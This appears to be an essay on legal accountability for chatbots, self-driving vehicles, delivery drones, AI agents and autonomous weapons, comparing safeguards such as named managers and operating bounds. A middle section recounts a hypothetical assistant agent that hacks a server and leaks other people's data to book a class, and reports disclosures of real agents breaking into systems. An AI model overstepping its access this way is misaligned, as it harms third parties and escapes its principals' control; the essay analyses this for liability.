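The simplest case involves one company and one customer. In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused the claim because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

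In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in British Columbia, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It considered the chatbot just a part of the airline's website.

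Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed its customers a duty of care, that the chatbot's answer was misleading, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal did not ask who had written the chatbot's answers or whether any employee knew they were wrong, so an employee's ignorance was no excuse. Because this was a finding of negligence, however, a company that had tested its chatbot carefully might have a defence. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court.

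Moffatt got the money without finding out why the chatbot had made the mistake. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the tribunal did not need any to decide the claim. That is enough for a refund, but if a system's mistake had led to a death, the family would want to know why it happened, and a regulator would need to know to prevent another.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

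The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* settles in advance which company will answer for a self-driving vehicle in Great Britain. Before the government authorises a vehicle, it must be satisfied that the vehicle can drive safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. The authorisation also sets operating bounds, because it states where and in what circumstances the vehicle can do this.

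Every authorised vehicle must have an *authorised self-driving entity*, probably its manufacturer or the developer of its software. This entity is responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the standard. It must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. A public register records its name, so an injured cyclist can find out whom to approach.

The other duties depend on whether the vehicle needs someone on board who can take over:

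| | User in charge | No user in charge |
|---|---|---|
| People in the vehicle | Someone who is able to take control | Passengers, or nobody |
| Who answers for how it drives itself | The authorised self-driving entity | The authorised self-driving entity |
| Who deals with problems on the journey | The vehicle, and the user once they have had time to take over | A licensed operator |

While the vehicle is driving itself, the user in charge commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. They must still be fit and qualified to drive, because they may need to take over. If the vehicle prompts them to take over, it must give them enough time to prepare, keep driving safely meanwhile, and alert them again when the time runs out. After that they lose their immunity, although the vehicle must still deal safely with a user who fails to respond. They also lose their immunity if they deliberately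 tamper with the vehicle so that it drives itself outside its authorised conditions.

The immunity would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, the only person prosecuted over the Tempe crash, because a car that needs someone to watch the road does not count as self-driving under the Act.

The Act makes it fairly easy to establish that a vehicle has done something wrong. A vehicle commits a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence with a human driver, and the Act disregards that imaginary driver's state of mind. The government can therefore act against the company when a vehicle runs a red light without proving what any employee knew or intended. It can order the company to prevent similar infractions, compensate other road users or pay a penalty, and it can suspend or withdraw the authorisation.

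Responsibility may be harder to divide between the self-driving entity and the licensed operator. The entity avoids these orders and penalties only if the operator's breach of its licensing rules *wholly* caused the infraction. Suppose a driverless taxi runs a red light because its camera is dirty, and the rules require the operator to clean it. The entity may still face an order or penalty if its software should have detected the dirt and stopped the taxi.

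The government can also choose whom to question. When an Australian committee investigated OpenAI, Sam Altman declined to appear and the company sent someone else. Under the British Act, the government could name the individual it wanted to interview, as long as they had done paid work for the company. Refusing to attend without a reasonable excuse would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The Act covers people with no other connection to the UK, though it might be hard to enforce against someone who stays abroad.

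A separate group of inspectors would investigate the causes of accidents, and under the Act their purpose is not to establish blame. Engineers may be more willing to explain a mistake to someone trying to prevent the next one.

### How far the Act is in force

Most of this is not yet in force. The official text of the Act, updated to 12 June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's notice on Part 5 and section 93 give this position:

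| Part of the Act | Status |
|---|---|
| Self-driving entities, licensed operators, nominated individuals and penalties | Not in force |
| Immunity for the user in charge | Not in force |
| Extension of older offences, such as tampering with a vehicle, to cover software | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Permits for automated passenger services | Mostly in force since 15 May 2026 |

The government cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport opened a consultation on a draft in June with *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft holds vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is higher than that of the average driver, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government*. The trade body expected a consultation on the rest of the rules around the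 end of the year. In *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, the law firm CMS expects the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* describes a pilot scheme under which companies can already apply to run vehicles without a driver. The vehicle must be listed as capable of driving itself, and it needs a special order exempting it from some older rules. Companies that carry paying passengers also need a permit, which requires plans for safety and for managing incidents. But a pilot taxi does not yet have an authorised self-driving entity, and its company does not face the Act's penalties for traffic infractions.

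### Whether penalties reach the people who decide

A company may decide that a penalty is cheaper than fixing a problem. Suppose a fault in a self-driving car would cost £10 million to repair, the company thinks it has a one in four chance of being caught, and the penalty would be £20 million:

0.25 × £20 million = £5 million

On these figures alone, the company saves £5 million by leaving the fault in place. Fixing it would be cheaper only if the penalty exceeded £40 million. A fixed maximum penalty that seems severe to a small firm may therefore have little effect on a large one.

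The Act allows ministers to make regulations that set the maximum penalty in relation to a company's turnover and add a further sum for each day a breach continues, but they have not yet done so. Suspending the authorisation is probably a stronger threat, because the company could no longer offer self-driving. Regulators may hesitate to suspend it once many people depend on the vehicles.

Even a large penalty on a company falls mainly on its shareholders. The manager who ignored the fault may have collected a bonus and left before anyone was hurt. If the organisation is a public hospital, the money may come out of the budget for treating patients.

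The Act can also make individuals criminally liable over safety information. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds safety-relevant information it has a duty to provide. A senior manager who consents to the offence or connives in it is also guilty. This covers a manager who reads a bad test result and agrees to hide it, but probably not one who deliberately avoided seeing it.

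To close that gap, regulations may require each self-driving entity and licensed operator to appoint a *nominated individual*, with that person's consent, to be responsible for the information it has to provide. If the company commits one of these offences, the nominee is guilty too unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to prevent it. Not knowing about the bad test result would not by itself be a defence.

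This is stricter than the rule for senior bankers, whose regulator has to show that they failed to take reasonable steps. The nominee also needs their own defence. The company's precautions would not automatically protect them, because a court deciding whether the nominee is guilty has to ignore any due diligence defence the company might have.

The maximum sentence for withholding or falsifying safety information is five years in prison. It rises to 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a greater risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and an incident of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. The 14-year maximum appears to apply to nominees too, because the Act treats them as having committed the original offence.

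The nominee is accountable for the information the company gives the government, not for everything the vehicle does. This is fairer than holding them accountable for every crash, because one person can check that the test results are complete even if they could not have predicted what the car would do at a particular junction. It also gives the nominee a strong reason to ask engineers about failures.

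But the Act does not require the nominee to be a manager, or give them, in its provisions on nomination, a budget, access to engineers' records or the power to delay a report. A company could pay a junior compliance officer to take the risk, which could make that officer another moral crumple zone. Ministers could prevent this by requiring companies to nominate someone senior and let that person see every safety test.

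### Drones beyond the pilot's sight

American drone rules are moving in a similar direction. For most commercial flights by small drones, a certified remote pilot is directly responsible for the flight and normally has to keep the drone in sight. These requirements make little sense for a delivery company whose drones fly planned routes by themselves, many miles from the nearest employee.

In *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules in August 2025, known as Part 108, for drone flights beyond the pilot's visual line of sight. The rules would move many of the pilot's duties to the operating company. According to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025), the company would have to design suitable training, keep detailed records, make sure its staff were qualified and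 fit for duty, and protect its systems from attack.

The proposal keeps two named roles. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety and security of the company's flights, much like an airline's accountable executive. Flight coordinators would oversee the drones in the air and intervene if necessary. Neither would need a pilot's certificate.

If a delivery drone crashed into a house, investigators could still ask the coordinator what they saw and did. They would also ask whether the company had trained the coordinator properly and whether it had given them too many drones to watch. The operations supervisor would have to explain how the company ran its flights, a much wider responsibility than the British nominee's. The two systems could be combined, with one person answering for operations and another for the accuracy of what the company tells the regulator.

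The rule was not yet final when AVweb published *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*. The White House office that reviews regulations had been examining the rule since 10 July 2026, and the Federal Aviation Administration had a legal deadline of 7 December to issue it. In July, Pete Meachum, a senior transport official, said the final version would be very close to what was already public, according to FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*. The final rule will therefore probably keep the named roles, although their details could change.

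### Several companies behind one agent

Air Canada sold the tickets, set the refund policy and ran the website, so Moffatt knew whom to sue. Someone harmed by an AI agent may face several companies and may never have heard of any of them.

Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, asked lawyers from government, universities, private practice and industry to examine this problem between March and May 2026. IMDA's resulting discussion paper, *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), starts from the position that an agent is not a legal person and cannot meaningfully be held accountable. The paper deals with civil claims, does not cover criminal or data protection law, and does not recommend specific policies, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents*.

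The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, a column by the technology chief of a Singapore government agency, illustrates the difficulty with an example. A woman asks her personal assistant agent to sign her up for a class at midnight. The server that holds her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information. Its reasoning log shows that it would normally have checked with her before doing something so serious, but it assumed she was asleep and the class might fill up.

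The people whose information leaked would have to answer three legal questions:

- **Duty of care:** Did the company have to consider them at all? The model's developer may not even know that this assistant exists.
- **Foreseeability:** Could the company have expected this kind of harm? Booking a class does not normally involve a cyberattack.
- **Causation:** Did the harm come from the model's training, the assistant's safeguards or the user's request? The evidence is in logs and code that the victims cannot see.

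The companies may have agreed who pays for what, but those contracts do not bind the victims, who never signed them. An earlier Singapore case, *Quoine v B2C2*, is of limited help. After a technical fault, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the judges looked at what its programmer had known and intended. They could do this because the program followed fixed rules, but an agent may take a step that no programmer considered.

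The column says that nobody could have predicted the hacking. That was easier to believe before July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed three incidents of its own. A company need only foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact class or server. A company that now gives an agent broad internet access will struggle to argue that unauthorised access was unforeseeable.

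One solution would be to make certain companies pay whether or not they were careless. The column objects that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would then face the same exposure as one that did not, and would have no reason to test. I​f testing works, however, the careful company will have fewer accidents to pay for. Suppose each leak costs $100,000, and careful testing reduces the number of leaks from 20 a year to two:

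20 × $100,000 = $2,000,000

2 × $100,000 = $200,000

The company would save $1.8 million a year, so it would still have a reason to test. The objection is stronger if every company pays the same amount into a shared compensation fund, because a careless company would then pay no more than a careful one. It is also unfair to charge a company that could not have prevented the leak, unless that company can recover the money from one that could.

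### Hilbert's five layers

Martin Hilbert, a communication professor at the University of California, Davis, proposes a way to divide responsibility by tracing human choices through five layers. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes his paper, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The layers might apply to the class-booking agent like this:

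| Layer | A choice that could matter | Who probably made it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Rewarding the agent for finishing its task | Model developer |
| Training and alignment | How much training it received in asking before it takes a risk | Model developer |
| Deployment | Letting it use hacking tools or act overnight without approval | Business that offers the assistant |
| User's instructions | Asking it to book a class at midnight | User |
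| Care after release | Ignoring reports that it had broken into other servers | Developer and business |

For each layer, a court would ask who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, whether a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger, and how to divide responsibility. The user made an ordinary request, so she would probably bear little or no responsibility. The business might bear much more if it could have blocked the hacking tools without making the assistant worse at booking classes. Hilbert does not think the framework can calculate exact percentages of fault.

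These layers add past decisions to the authority map. A map made today shows who can change the agent's permissions, but it may leave out the person who chose the agent's objective two years ago and has since moved to another company. Someone bringing a claim against the original company does not need to find that person, provided the company kept a record of the decision.

Hilbert acknowledges that courts may be unable to separate the companies' contributions. He draws an analogy with Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, which can require one company to pay for the whole clean-up if the harm cannot be divided. Suppose the leak costs its victims $500,000. Under a similar rule, they could collect the full amount from either the developer or the business, which could then seek a contribution from the other. If the business had gone bankrupt, the developer would bear the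 loss instead of the victims.

This is harsh on a wealthy company that played a minor part, and it might make developers reluctant to supply small businesses. But the companies, unlike the victims, can negotiate with each other, demand tests and buy insurance before an agent is released.

Victims also need evidence. Hilbert suggests that when foreseeable harm occurs, courts could presume that the company was careless unless it shows that it took adequate care. The Air Canada case is a modest precedent for putting pressure on the party that holds the evidence. The airline disputed Moffatt's figures but produced no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so the tribunal assumed that this evidence would not have helped the airline. Hilbert's presumption would go further, since a company that had kept no test records could lose for that reason alone.

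His framework is a proposal that no court has tried. People could also wait years for a lawsuit to finish while the agent continued to operate. Britain's approach to self-driving vehicles would be quicker, because victims would know from the start which company had to answer. A government could likewise require every agent that can spend money or change other people's data to have one registered company that compensates victims first and then recovers money from its suppliers. That company would need enough money or insurance to pay, which would keep some small firms out of the market, but a company that went bankrupt after the first serious leak would be of little use to victims.

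## The same failures under each design

A company that must compensate anyone its machines injure also has to decide how to prevent the injuries. It could appoint an accountable manager, document who has authority, limit when the machines may operate or check which version they are running. Each measure costs money and prevents different accidents. An invented example shows the differences.

### Twenty delivery drones

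Suppose a company delivers parcels with 20 small drones, which fly low across a cycle path near the end of a popular route. Their obstacle detector, bought from a vendor, gives each object a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a person, and the drone stops and hovers if the score reaches 0.50. The company tested the drones in winds of up to 10 metres a second and set that as their operating limit. A named fleet manager is accountable for the drones and can ground them.

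Four accidents happen on different days:

- **Failure A:** Overnight, the vendor installs an update that raises the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70. In the morning a drone gives a cyclist a score of 0.62, flies on and hits her. The wind is 8.
- **Failure B:** A drone running the approved version takes off in a wind of 13, and a gust blows it into a cyclist.
- **Failure C:** A drone running the approved version, in a wind of 8, fails to detect a cyclist carrying a large board. He looks unlike anything in the company's tests.
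- **Failure D:** A drone's self-test detects a dirty camera, so the drone correctly refuses to take off. An operator who is behind schedule overrides the refusal, and the drone hits a cyclist it could not detect.

The table shows what happens if the company uses only one design. If it has only a named manager, the wind limit appears only in the manual. An authority map lists who can change, launch or ground the drones, but doesn't take away anyone's power. Operating bounds keep a drone on the ground when it measures wind above 10, although an operator can override any refusal. With a verified configuration, each drone compares its program, weights and settings with an approved list every morning and stays grounded if they differ.

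| Failure | Design used alone | Prevents the harm? | What it records | Who can answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: update | Named manager | No | Her name and duties | The manager, for letting the vendor install updates unseen |
| A | Authority map | Only if the company acts on it | The vendor's power to change the threshold | The vendor, and whoever gave it that power |
| A | Operating bounds | No | A flight within the limits | Nobody, on this evidence |
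| A | Verified configuration | Yes | The old and new thresholds | The vendor, for the change |
| B: wind | Named manager | Perhaps | Any order she gave | The manager |
| B | Authority map | No | Who could launch or ground the drone | The operator who launched it |
| B | Operating bounds | Yes | The wind reading and the refusal | Whoever set the limit |
| B | Verified configuration | No | A match with the approved version | Whoever approved a version that can take off in any wind |
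| C: board | Named manager | No | Her name and duties | The manager, even if she is not at fault |
| C | Authority map | No | Who could approve the detector | Whoever approved it |
| C | Operating bounds | No | A flight within the limits | Whoever set the limits |
| C | Verified configuration | No | The exact version that failed | Whoever tested and approved it |
| D: override | Named manager | No | Her name and duties | The manager, for training and schedules |
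| D | Authority map | Only if the company acts on it | The operator's power to override alone | The operator, and whoever gave them that power |
| D | Operating bounds | No | The refusal and the override | The operator |
| D | Verified configuration | No | A match, including the override function | Whoever approved that function |

### The vendor's update

Operating bounds give a misleading result for failure A. The drone was on its usual route in an acceptable wind, so nothing in its flight log looks wrong. If the company kept no other records, it might sincerely believe that the cyclist caused the accident.

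The manager was asleep when the update arrived, and the vendor hadn't told her about it. She can ground the fleet as soon as she hears about the accident, but she can't explain why it happened. It is still fair to ask why she accepted a contract that let the vendor change the drones without her consent.

The configuration check prevents the accident because 0.70 doesn't match the approved 0.50. It would not help if the company had approved the new threshold. Suppose false alarms made the drones abandon 60 deliveries a day, and the update cut that to 10. A company in a hurry might approve the update after a few successful test flights. The drone would then pass the check and still hit the cyclist.

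### The windy day

The manager has a better chance of preventing failure B. A forecast usually gives her several hours' warning, and she can ground the fleet with one message even if she knows nothing about the detector. But she might be on holiday, or the forecast might miss a gust between tall buildings.

Operating bounds are more reliable, provided that the drone measures the wind it is going to meet. A sensor next to the depot wall might read 7 when the wind above the roof is 13. The company also needs to decide what a drone should do if the wind rises after take-off. Suppose the drone flies through the air at 15 metres a second and is 3 kilometres downwind of the depot. In still air it could get home in 200 seconds. Flying into a wind of 13, it would take

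3,000 ÷ (15 − 13) = 1,500 seconds

or 25 minutes, by which time its battery might be empty. It would probably be safer to land nearby, so the company should choose landing places along each route in advance.

This drone passes the configuration check because it is running the approved version. But the company never tested that version in a wind of 13, so passing the check does not show that this flight is safe.

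### The cyclist with the board

None of the designs prevents failure C, and more testing might not have prevented it either. Suppose one cyclist in 10,000 carries a large board, and the company tested the detector on 2,000 cyclists chosen at random. The chance that none of them had a board is

0.9999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 82%

If each of the 20 drones then passes 50 cyclists a day, the fleet will pass 10,000 cyclists in ten days, and on average one of them will be carrying a board. Within two weeks, the fleet could easily encounter a case that the tests had missed.

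The configuration check confirms that all 20 drones run the same version of the detector, so they all have the same weakness. This helps after the accident, because investigators can load that version, show it boards of different sizes and find out when it fails. The company can then ground the fleet, or forbid low flight over cycle paths until the vendor has fixed the detector. If the company didn't know which version had failed, it couldn't tell whether a fix had worked.

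The manager can explain the accident and apologise, and the company can pay the cyclist. Whether anyone is at fault depends partly on where the drones fly. In most towns a cyclist with a large board is unusual, but if the route passes a surfing beach, the people who planned the tests should have thought of it.

### The override

Operating bounds don't prevent failure D. The drone did block the flight, but the company had given the operator the power to override the block. The configuration check doesn't prevent the failure either, because the override function was part of the version the company approved.

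It is easiest to hold an individual accountable for this failure, because the operator saw the warning, had time to clean the camera and chose to launch. But the manager may also be accountable if she set a schedule that operators could meet only by overriding refusals. In that case, replacing this operator would not prevent the next accident.

People have often disabled or skipped the safeguards on industrial robots. *AUDITA* (2026), a paper on tracing the causes of accidents involving autonomous systems, compiled 42 public records of robot accidents, mostly from American workplace safety investigations. In 11 of them, somebody had omitted a safeguard, for example by failing to lock out the power, and in another six, protections were pre-empted or defeated. Only one involved a chain of delegation. The records are not a random sample, and vendors rarely update factory robots overnight, so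 the records are better evidence that failure D is dangerous than that failure A is rare.

The company could remove the override function, but then it might be unable to move a drone that had landed on a road and would not take off. It would be better to require a second person to approve an override. An authority map would show that one operator acting alone can currently use the override to launch a drone, but someone would still have to change that permission.

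### How the designs depend on one another

If the company uses all four designs, the configuration check prevents failure A, the operating bounds prevent failure B, and a second person has a chance to prevent failure D. The company can also investigate failure C properly. But the designs work together only if the company understands how they depend on one another.

The design depends on the test results, which apply to one configuration flying within one set of bounds. If the vendor changes the threshold, or the company raises the wind limit to 12, the results no longer cover what the drones are doing. The company therefore has to control who can change the configuration or the bounds, which is the purpose of the authority map. Someone also has to answer for each decision to allow a change, because otherwise nobody will have to show that it was reasonable.

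*Physical AI* (2026), a review of AI systems that act in the physical world, similarly points out that replacing a model and increasing a machine's permitted speed can each undermine a different part of the safety argument. It recommends recording who approved a change, which assumptions they reconsidered and what evidence supports continued operation.

Suppose the manager wants to raise the wind limit to 12 because the company is losing too many deliveries in winter. She first has to check whether she has permission to change it. The company then has to test the drones, including the detector, in winds between 10 and 12, because the detector may give cyclists lower scores when the camera shakes. If the results are good enough, she records the new limit and the reasons for it, and the company adds it to the approved configuration. Each drone has to confirm that it has the new limit before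 it flies.

The wind limit is one of the drone's settings, so anyone who can change the settings can change the limit. If the vendor's update key lets it change every setting, the vendor could remove the limit by accident. If the key also lets the vendor change the approved list, the configuration check won't detect the mistake. The company should find out what the key can change before relying on either safeguard.

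The manager doesn't have to answer for every decision. Hill argues that people should be answerable in proportion to their influence and control, and that commissioning a system, maintaining the evidence about it, approving it and acting on its output may be jobs for different people. In the delivery company, the division might look like this:

| Decision | What it relies on | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
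| The detector is good enough | Tests of one version within the bounds | Head of testing |
| The drones may fly in winds of up to 10 | Flights in those winds | Fleet manager |
| The drones are running the approved version | A report from each drone | Head of maintenance |
| Operators may override a refusal with a colleague's consent | The authority map and records of past overrides | Director of operations |
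| Injured people receive compensation | The company's money and insurance | The company |

After an accident, the company still has to work out which of these decisions went wrong. *SecODD* (2026), a framework for autonomous cyber defence, follows the evidence to the safeguard that failed and the party that could have prevented or detected the failure. The organisation using the system answers for failures of its operating bounds, logs or update checks. The vendor answers for unsafe updates to the model or the rules it follows, and the infrastructure provider answers if evidence fails to arrive.

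Under this division, the delivery company and the vendor would both have to answer for failure A, the company for letting the vendor install an unchecked update and the vendor for supplying an unsafe one. Responsibility for failure C is harder to assign because nobody made a bad update and every safeguard worked as designed. The company and the vendor should therefore agree before the first flight who will compensate people for such accidents.

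*SecODD* also requires rehearsals of the procedure for restoring a safe state. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, a system in one of the framework's two higher tiers loses its authority to act until it passes a new test. The same rule would be sensible for the drones, since a manager who has never tried to ground all 20 at once can't know whether the order will reach them.

### The price of using all four

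The largest cost may be delay. Suppose the vendor releases an update every month and the company takes ten days to test it. The fleet will then be behind the vendor's latest version for

12 × 10 = 120 days a year

or about a third of the time. If an update fixes a serious fault, people on the cycle path remain exposed to that fault while the company tests the fix. The wind limit also costs deliveries. If each drone makes 30 deliveries a day and the wind is too strong for a tenth of the time, the company loses about 60 of its 600 daily deliveries.

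More safeguards also produce more false refusals. Suppose the self-test, the wind check and the configuration check each wrongly ground 1% of flights, independently of each other. The share of flights that at least one of them wrongly grounds is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%

which is about 18 flights a day. Operators who see 18 mistaken refusals a day may start to assume that every refusal is a mistake. The company could therefore cause failure D by adding safeguards against failures A and B, unless it also makes those safeguards more accurate.

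A second person to review overrides would cost more than it first appears. If the drones fly for 14 hours a day, seven days a week, and each employee works 35 hours, the company needs

14 × 7 ÷ 35 = 2.8 employees

to keep one extra person on duty. A small company might ask the manager and two deputies to take turns being on call instead. This would be cheaper, but a deputy who has to approve an override from a supermarket queue may not ask many questions.

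Some software architects doubt that a company can save money by relying on one accountable person. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) describes a focus group whose participants agreed that a human must always be accountable. But one of them said that people would not accept a single person being accountable for a huge system. In that participant's view, either the company that supplies the AI has to pay for the damage, or the organisation using it needs "an appropriate amount of staff that can really oversee your system". The group was small, but the delivery company does face this choice.

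Storing the records is inexpensive, but managing them costs more. If each flight produces 0.2 gigabytes of video and measurements, 600 flights a day produce 120 gigabytes, and the company would need about 11 terabytes to keep 90 days of records. The videos will also show people in their gardens, so the company needs rules on who may watch them and when to delete them. It should keep the records of accidents and near misses for longer, because a claim may arrive after the 90 days.

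Some costs don't rise with the number of drones. Testing an update takes about as long for 20 drones as for 2,000, so a small company pays much more for each delivery. It might save money by sharing tests with its vendor's other customers, as long as they all use the same configuration within similar bounds.

### Deveraux's four pillars

Militaries face a similar choice of safeguards, but with far more serious consequences. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) proposes rules for using lethal autonomous weapons. He thinks the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers development and testing in some detail but gives commanders too little guidance on when and how to use the weapons. His framework has four pillars: certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

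Certification applies to operators, who would earn a formal qualification through classes and simulated missions, much as soldiers already do to become observers who direct fire from several services. The Pentagon would choose an organisation to manage doctrine and training, or let each service choose its own.

Authority determines which commander may release a weapon. Deveraux would let the level of command vary with the theatre and the weapon. A division or joint task force might control weapons that operate deep in enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could use less controversial ones. He warns against reserving every decision for the most senior officials, because the weapons would then rarely be available when units needed them. In his view, a trained staff that plans a lawful attack has exercised the human judgement the directive requires.

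Restrictions work like operating bounds. The Pentagon could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that are easy to confuse with civilian ones. But Deveraux would leave most restrictions to a checklist that commanders complete for each mission, covering flight paths, the area of attack, the types of target and how long the weapon may operate without human contact. The checklist would give commanders more discretion than Carey's map of cells, which sets a ceiling on autonomy for each area.

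For accountability, Deveraux wants a team that includes technical experts to investigate whenever a weapon attacks something its commander did not intend. The results would go to everyone who develops the weapons, uses them or trains others to use them, perhaps through a database like the one the Pentagon uses for aviation accidents. He does not think the Army must always dismiss a commander or operator after a mistake.

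The framework deals well with failures B and D. The checklist would make a commander think about conditions in advance, and a qualified operator should know when to trust a refusal. The framework is weaker on failure A, because none of its four pillars includes a check that the weapon is running the version the military tested. The operator's qualification could also go out of date if an update changed how the weapon selects targets. Testing rules elsewhere may cover this, but a commander using only the checklist would not find out about the update.

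One of Deveraux's own scenarios shows how failure C could happen in war. He suggests that autonomous weapons could search for an enemy command post by looking for tents with strong radio emissions, but a field hospital might also have tents and radios. If the testers had not thought of this, a trained operator could follow every restriction and still send the weapon to attack the hospital. An investigation would help protect the next hospital, and the commander would have to explain why the search area was thought to contain no hospitals.

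Deveraux also describes a weapon kept out of service by the risk of such mistakes. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition was a small American weapon that could search an area for targets by itself. According to former deputy defence secretary Robert Work, whom Deveraux quotes, developers tested it successfully but the Pentagon never fielded it. Pentagon leaders worried about unintended attacks, especially if the weapon searched a larger area or for longer, and they recognised that the successful tests did not justify use within wider bounds.

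His most debatable claim is that a human is always in the loop, because people design every weapon and decide when and where to use it. This is a useful reminder that responsibility begins long before an attack. But if every weapon meets the definition, it can't help anyone tell well-controlled weapons from badly controlled ones, so the four pillars have to provide the criteria for that.

### Permissions that can only get narrower

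*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a combination that depends more on technical enforcement. It applies its scheme, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, to Australian defence, where a named Accountable Officer must already answer for each AI-enabled function. Each capability would have a register entry identifying the Department of Defence as the legally responsible party. A linked document would name the Accountable Officer and state how much authority they had received. A handover to another officer would take effect through a recorded amendment to that document.

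When the officer delegated authority, the recipient would get a digital credential with a ceiling on what it permits. Each further delegation could only narrow that authority. If *P*₀ is the set of actions the officer may authorise, *P*₁ what a subordinate may do and *P*₂ what that subordinate may pass on, then

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂

The officer would remain accountable throughout. A delivery company could use the same idea to give its vendor a credential that lets it propose updates but not install them. If the drones enforced that limit, the vendor could not have caused failure A on its own.

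An administrator who can obtain several narrow credentials can still gain broad authority. Wu and colleagues' method is designed to find this problem. The credentials also don't establish whether an update is safe. An authorised person could approve the 0.70 threshold without understanding its effect, and the system would record the mistaken approval accurately.

The two proposals would therefore complement each other. Deveraux focuses on whether people are competent and have thought about the mission, while the Australian scheme focuses on whether they had permission and left a record. A military that adopted both would still need to test each version of a system and confirm which one was in use.

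### Whether past cases can show that one safeguard is too few

A single counterexample disproves the claim that a safeguard always works, and the drone example provides at least one for each design. It can't show how often each design would fail in practice, because the four failures were invented to bring out the differences between the designs, so counting the "Yes" entries in the table would be meaningless.

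Researchers can try the same exercise on real incidents by imagining that one safeguard had been in place, keeping everything else the same, and judging whether the harm would still have happened. This is difficult because a safeguard can also change how people behave. If the delivery company had added a second person to approve overrides, the first operator might have become less careful, expecting the colleague to catch any mistake.

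Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, used a large-scale version of this method. Two language models from different companies independently coded about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI, following a protocol he had fixed in advance. Nobody halted the system in about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept. Where a stop had been possible, Perez examined what was missing. For informational, economic and societal harms, it was mostly legal or institutional authority, while for physical harms and AI agents it was mostly the technical ability to stop the system.

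This supports the view that different failures need different safeguards. A manager with legal authority can't stop a drone that can't receive her order, and a working stop button doesn't help if nobody has permission to press it. But two language models may share the same mistaken assumptions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent investigators. News reports of an incident may also omit the details needed to judge whether someone could have stopped it.

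Collections of incidents also have the weakness that they mostly contain cases in which safeguards failed, because a drone that correctly stays on the ground does not make the news. A safeguard that prevents 99 accidents and misses one may appear only once in the collection, as a failure. A study of the collection can show that the safeguard is not enough, but it will understate how useful it is.

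Small studies have to be especially cautious. *Silent Success* (2026) examines nine cases in which a check appeared to succeed without establishing what people thought it had. The paper acknowledges that it analysed nearly all of them after the fact, and that this gives no basis for claiming to predict new kinds of failure. Even if researchers picked nine incidents at random and a safeguard would have prevented all nine, they could only be 95% confident that it works in at least

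0.05^(1/9) ≈ 72%

of similar incidents. It might still fail in more than a quarter of them.

It is also easier to agree that a system falls short than that it is good enough. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scored eleven real incidents and a hypothetical system meant to meet its standard. Three other raters were also able to use the framework to identify systems that did not comply. But all three gave the hypothetical system between 0.80 and 0.82, below the threshold for compliance. The paper leaves open whether any deployable system would pass. A study of past accidents could similarly make a strong case against relying on one safeguard without showing that any particular combination is sufficient.

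Researchers can check some of their judgements against official investigations. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI analyses policy failures, does this for 11 cases by treating the failure that an official inquiry identified as the correct answer. Inquiries can be wrong too, but they usually have access to witnesses and internal documents that outside researchers lack.

A company can get more direct evidence by deliberately causing failures where nobody can get hurt. The delivery company could change the threshold on a drone in its hangar and see whether the drone refuses to start. It could send the wind sensor a false reading of 13, or ask an operator to request an override that a careful colleague ought to reject. These trials would show whether the safeguards against these three failures worked, but they would not reveal a weakness nobody had thought of, such as the cyclist with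 the board.
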